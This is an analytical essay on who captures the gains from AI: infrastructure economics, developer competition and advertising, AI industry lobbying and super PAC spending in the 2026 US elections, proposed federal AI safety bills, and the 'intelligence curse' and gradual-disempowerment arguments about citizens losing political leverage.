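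AI needs constant spending on equipment. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* compares AI with railways, electricity and telecommunications. In all three, many investors lost money in a crash and a few firms took over the industry, but the public still gained because the tracks, power stations and cables lasted for decades. The owners could not take most of the gain because regulators eventually limited what railways and electricity companies charged, and because the owners knew little about their customers' businesses and rarely competed with them.

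Kshirsagar expects less of this from AI. Kshirsagar estimates that chips last one to three years, so a failed data centre would leave little for newcomers to buy cheaply. Cloud companies and developers can watch what their customers build and then sell a rival product, and no regulator caps their prices. The estimate of chip life is on the short side, since Alphabet, for example, has spread the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts. Kshirsagar also treats Anthropic as tied to Amazon, but Anthropic now also buys computing power from Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI.

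However, high fixed costs can help buyers for a time. A company that has already paid for its chips will accept almost any price that covers the cost of running them, just as early printers sold books cheaply once they had paid for the paper. Too much capacity would probably bring prices down quickly, but the resulting losses could drive out the weaker sellers.

Because one model can serve every industry, AI developers can spread their costs over a larger market than any publisher had. This strengthens the economies of scale that worry Korinek and Vipra. But the larger market also attracts well-funded rivals, and many buyers are big companies that can negotiate or train their own models. Anthropic had about 250 customers that each spent more than $10 million in a year. If the businesses that use AI compete strongly with each other, most of their savings will reach consumers through lower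 prices for what those businesses sell. Overall, the larger market probably benefits users if there are several developers, and otherwise a single firm.

AI can also influence what people see and buy. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August their annualised revenue was $1 billion, about 2% of the company's total of roughly $50 billion. Advertising is therefore not yet a large source of rent. An assistant that books a hotel or picks a supplier would have more power over what people buy than an advertisement beside an answer. Hotels might pay to be chosen, much as record labels paid disc jockeys, and the user might never see the alternatives. But an assistant that worked only for its user could compare every hotel in seconds and take power away from today's booking sites and search engines. The outcome will depend on who pays for the assistant and how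 easily users can switch to another. The developer is in a strong position if users can't take their history with them or if the assistant comes built into a phone.

### The case that competition will pass most gains to users

A lot of evidence supports the view that users will gain most. The price of a given AI ability has fallen faster than that of almost any other product, and customers can change models within days. Each new model soon has competitors, and free models limit what anyone can charge for ordinary work. In the third quarter, OpenAI would have needed to more than double its prices without losing a customer to cover its costs, even on the adjusted measure, so its investors are paying for part of what its users receive. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2.2% of the gains from innovation makes it look normal for users to gain most. Nvidia's high margins may also be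 temporary, because they give Google, Amazon and others a strong reason to make their own chips.

On this view, some concentration would not matter much. Three or four developers could still compete hard, and a small share of a very large gain would be enough to keep them investing. Users would also benefit from research even if today's investors never earned back the money they spent on it, just as railway passengers benefited from lines whose builders went bankrupt.

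According to its accounts, Anthropic received $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving them, so customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to run the models. Most of the difference goes into research and new models, because a developer that stopped investing in them would soon fall behind. If rivals dropped out, the remaining developers could cut that spending without cutting their prices, and the savings would become profit.

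Investors seem to expect AI developers to keep much of the income from AI. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic sought $1.4 trillion for its stock market listing. Together, these valuations are about 25 times the two companies' annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors overestimated what technology companies would keep in the late 1990s and may be doing so again. But developers have made commitments to suppliers that leave them little room for revenue to fall below expectations. If demand falls short, some developers will have to sell computing power cheaply or close, so prices could drop sharply for users and then rise once fewer sellers remain.

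## From income to political influence over AI development

Companies can spend part of their income to influence the rules that determine how much of it they keep. Publishers, record labels and broadcasters all did this. AI companies have started to do the same, although their spending in the 2026 American elections brought them less than they had hoped.

### How income turns into rules

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small industry often beats a much larger public in politics. Suppose a rule would move $1 billion a year from 100 million users to five companies. Each company would gain $200 million a year, which gives it good reason to hire lobbyists. Each user would lose $10 a year, too little to justify the time it takes to read the bill. If some users did fight the rule and win, those who did nothing would benefit just as much.

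George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. A subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it, so he thought established firms would usually prefer rules that keep competitors out or hold back substitutes. Butter producers, for example, wanted governments to restrict margarine.

A firm can also gain influence by running something the government needs. Officials then hesitate to punish the firm, and they may depend on it for the technical facts they need to write new rules. If a rule protects the firm's rent, the firm can spend part of that rent defending the rule.

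Some of the media cases fit this account. On the older reading of its charter, the Stationers' Company got its monopoly by policing books for the Crown. Radio stations kept their free frequencies under the 1934 Act, and broadcasters' campaign against the musicians' union helped bring about the Lea Act. Other cases don't fit it. A Scottish reprinter beat the London booksellers in court in 1774, and Aeolian's rivals got a compulsory licence in 1909. The networks lost to the FCC in the Supreme Court in 1943, and the musicians' union won its recording fund in 1944.

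Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) helps explain the exceptions. Politicians need votes as well as industry support, so they rarely give an industry everything it wants, and groups that organise against it usually get something. Stigler's theory alone also doesn't easily explain the 1978 law that opened American airlines to competition, since most of the big airlines opposed it.

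### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the American government have to report their lobbying spending every quarter. The table's first-quarter figures come from Fortune (2026) and the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against big technology companies. The second-quarter figures come from *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

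| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google (all of Alphabet in the first quarter) | $4.13 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | Nearly $2 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, estimates in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's totals are higher than the company figures in the table, so the two can't be compared directly.

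These sums are small relative to the companies' income. Anthropic spent about 2 cents on lobbying for every $100 it received from customers in the first half of the year. At its latest rate of operating profit, Nvidia earns its quarterly lobbying budget in about two minutes. Nvidia makes far more from AI than Anthropic does but spends less on lobbying, so income alone doesn't explain how much companies lobby.

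Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked in 2003 why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth. They found little evidence that campaign contributions change lawmakers' votes, and argued that people mostly give because they enjoy taking part. If contributions reliably bought favourable rules, companies would presumably spend far more. But official lobbying figures leave out some of the cheapest kinds of influence, such as a chief executive's meeting with the president.

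Some lobbying is also defensive. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards in the second quarter. In June, the government put export controls on the company's most advanced models, then lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

### Two super PAC networks

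Far more money went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026) calculated that AI companies, their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profit groups linked to the industry. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give money to candidates.

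The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). By April, the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

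Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit group behind the network, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections. The condition may have little effect, because a gift that pays for policy work lets the group spend other donations on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PAC. In 2025, Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to super PACs it had set up itself, according to Issue One (2025).

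Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. They followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which rewards friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily against a few opponents. A super PAC that has beaten one well-known critic may not need to attack the others, because lawmakers who fear being next will be careful how they vote. It can therefore threaten hundreds of seats with the same money, as long as lawmakers believe the money can beat them.

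### How their candidates did

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November. The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Estimates of the AI groups' spending there range from $21.3 million to $27 million, depending on which groups they include. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) quotes Lasher telling the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

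The table shows this race and seven others in which the networks spent money and faced real opposition. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
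| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, with an allied group | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz | $0.86 million for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint | – | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $0.51 million for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | – | $0.60 million against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
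| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $0.96 million for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Marques lost in November |

Each network took sides in five of these contests and was on the winning side in two. Their overall records look much better. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the summer, 25 had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. Most of these candidates were favourites, and Fairshake's results show how much this matters. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

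Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The election results are weak evidence of what the money would achieve in an ordinary year, because Democrats won control of Congress and many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. But AI money had also become something to campaign against. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in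 key races. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

American broadcasters have a station in or near almost every congressional district, which helps to explain why so many members of Congress have opposed a royalty for performers. AI companies also have a local presence through their data centres, but the data centres lose them votes.

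### The federal bills

The money was mainly meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Federal bills are therefore a reasonable test of what the money bought. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Representative Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

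Anthropic had been confidentially circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

| Proposal | Stopping a model | Evaluation and liability | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Regulator can block dangerous models | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws stay in force |
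| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Evaluations | Stronger state laws stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act | Regulator can block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for unintended actions that harm others | Stronger state laws stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Government must show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators need no licence | Would override some state laws |

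The most important difference is who has to act when the evidence is unclear. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model sometimes helps with a cyberattack, but nobody knows how often. The MONITOR Act would let the regulator withhold approval while it investigated, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the company release the model unless the government persuaded a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which would be very hard to prove from a few test results.

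There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because officials could use a power of approval to punish a company they disliked, and a judge would make that harder. It is less clear why a developer's evaluators should need no licence. Licensing might leave too few evaluators, but without it a developer could choose a lenient one, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could choose which agency rated their bonds. Anthropic said it would rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

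None of the three bills in Congress gives Leading the Future what it wants most, since each leaves stronger state laws in force. Like the radio royalty bill, they will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first, and most bills in any Congress fail. Without a federal law, the industry avoids federal regulation, but developers have to comply with each state's rules, so Leading the Future needs Congress to pass a law. Blocking a law is usually easier than passing one, and American broadcasters have blocked a performers' royalty for decades.

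Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The industry would then have another chance to influence the details, when fewer voters were paying attention. Stigler's theory may apply better at that stage than on election day.

### Where developers oppose one another

Competition between developers has made it harder for the industry to take a single political position. In New York's 12th District and Florida's 25th, the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent on opposite sides. Public First spent more on the Bores race in New York than Leading the Future did, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

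Critics see another motive in Anthropic's support for regulation. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat quoted by Earle, said that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, since the cost of safety tests and lawyers, like that of licence fees, would burden a start-up more than a large developer.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account of such alliances in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol on Sundays. A company can be sincere about a danger and also profit from the rule against it, so its motives are hard to infer from its position. The content of the rule is better evidence. New York's RAISE Act applies only to large developers, so it does not protect them from small ones, as an approval system covering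 every new model would. Anthropic's own draft seems poorly suited to shutting out competitors, because it would make blocking any model difficult.

Disagreement between developers protects the public only on the issues where they disagree. Developers face publishers and record labels on training data, and both have money and lobbyists. Their main opponents on data centres are residents, who are harder to organise but have been winning votes. If all developers wanted the same exemption from liability, no comparable group would represent the people a model might one day harm, because those people don't yet know who they are.

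### The intelligence curse

A more serious worry is that AI income could make citizens' support unnecessary. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by analogy with the "resource curse" in countries that depend on oil. A government that relies on taxing its people's work has more reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them than one that lives on oil income. Drago and Laine argue that if AI can do most work, companies and states will have similarly weak reasons to invest in people.

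A government's dependence on taxes from work gives workers power. If a government collects $80 of every $100 in revenue from people's work and $20 from companies that own machines, a general strike that halved earnings would cost it $40. If AI reversed those proportions, the same strike would cost it $10. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so the government still depends heavily on people with jobs.

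Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, officials and soldiers. An unpopular order can fail if enough people refuse to carry it out. They argue that this protection weakens as AI takes over these roles, even if nobody intends it and no AI system rebels. Each change also makes the next easier. Companies that need fewer workers gain money and influence, which they can use to obtain laws that favour further automation. Kulveit and his colleagues think people could permanently lose control this way.

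The theatre musicians went through a small version of this when sound film made their strikes useless. They could still vote, but voting didn't bring their jobs back. But they could look for other work, and the wider economy still needed workers. Drago, Laine, Kulveit and Douglas are concerned with a future in which most people are in the musicians' position at once.

### Replies to the argument

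The oil analogy is disputed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared countries and found that those that relied more on oil were less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. In a 2014 reply, Jørgen Andersen and Ross argued that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income from foreign companies.

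If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of income depends on whether it goes straight to the rulers. Income from AI mostly goes to private companies and their suppliers, and much of the benefit goes to users. A state that owned the only powerful AI system would be closer to the oil case, as would a company that had no serious competitors and could ignore the state.

Institutions matter too. Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it put much of the income into a public fund. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, but they receive large pensions and have a great deal of political influence because they vote. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that states built these institutions when they needed mass taxation and mass armies, and that the institutions might not survive without that need. Past cases can't settle this, because no state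 has yet managed without its people's work.

Another objection is that people may remain necessary, because AI could raise the value of the tasks it can't do. The Danish study found no measurable effect on average pay or hours in 2023 and 2024, which means that the process has not gone far. But this is weak reassurance about systems that can already finish a day's programming on their own, and the fall in hiring of young workers is evidence against the objection.

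AI also still needs land, electricity and building permits. The November votes against data centres gave residents a power that doesn't depend on their jobs. But companies can build elsewhere, and a national government might overrule local objections if it considered data centres essential to its security.

Drago and Laine don't think the outcome is inevitable. They recommend spreading AI widely, building tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions before governments stop depending on people's work.

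### What media history can add

The firms in the five media cases mostly won rules for their own trade. These rules were worth a lot of money, but they didn't give booksellers control of Parliament or NBC control of Congress.

Media owners have sometimes won much more. Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's main private television networks, became prime minister in 1994. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares towns that received his channels early with towns that received them later. Early access raised his party's vote by about one percentage point in 1994, although the channels had at first shown mostly light entertainment. The effect was small but lasted for several elections. An AI assistant that people consult every day could plausibly have a similar influence, which would be harder to notice because each user sees different answers.

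Governments have also taken control of new media. Maja Adena and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that radio reduced support for the Nazis while the Weimar government controlled the news, and increased it after the Nazis took over the stations in 1933. Because radio helped whoever was in power, limits on how a government may use AI could matter as much as limits on the companies that sell it.

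The closest parallel to AI may be the Stationers' Company, if the Crown did value it for policing books. Governments never needed record labels or photo agencies to function, but they already use AI for security and administration. Bloomberg Government reported that a dispute over military use involved both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026. A defence ministry that had built its systems around one developer's models could not easily fine that company or suspend its products.

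Developers also depend on governments, which are large customers and can restrict their exports, as Anthropic found in June. The bargaining rule from the first section suggests that the balance of power depends on how easily a government can switch developers. If a ministry can move its work to another developer within weeks, it has a good outside option and can enforce the law against any of them. If moving would take years, or if only one developer's models were good enough, the company could resist rules it disliked without spending anything on elections.
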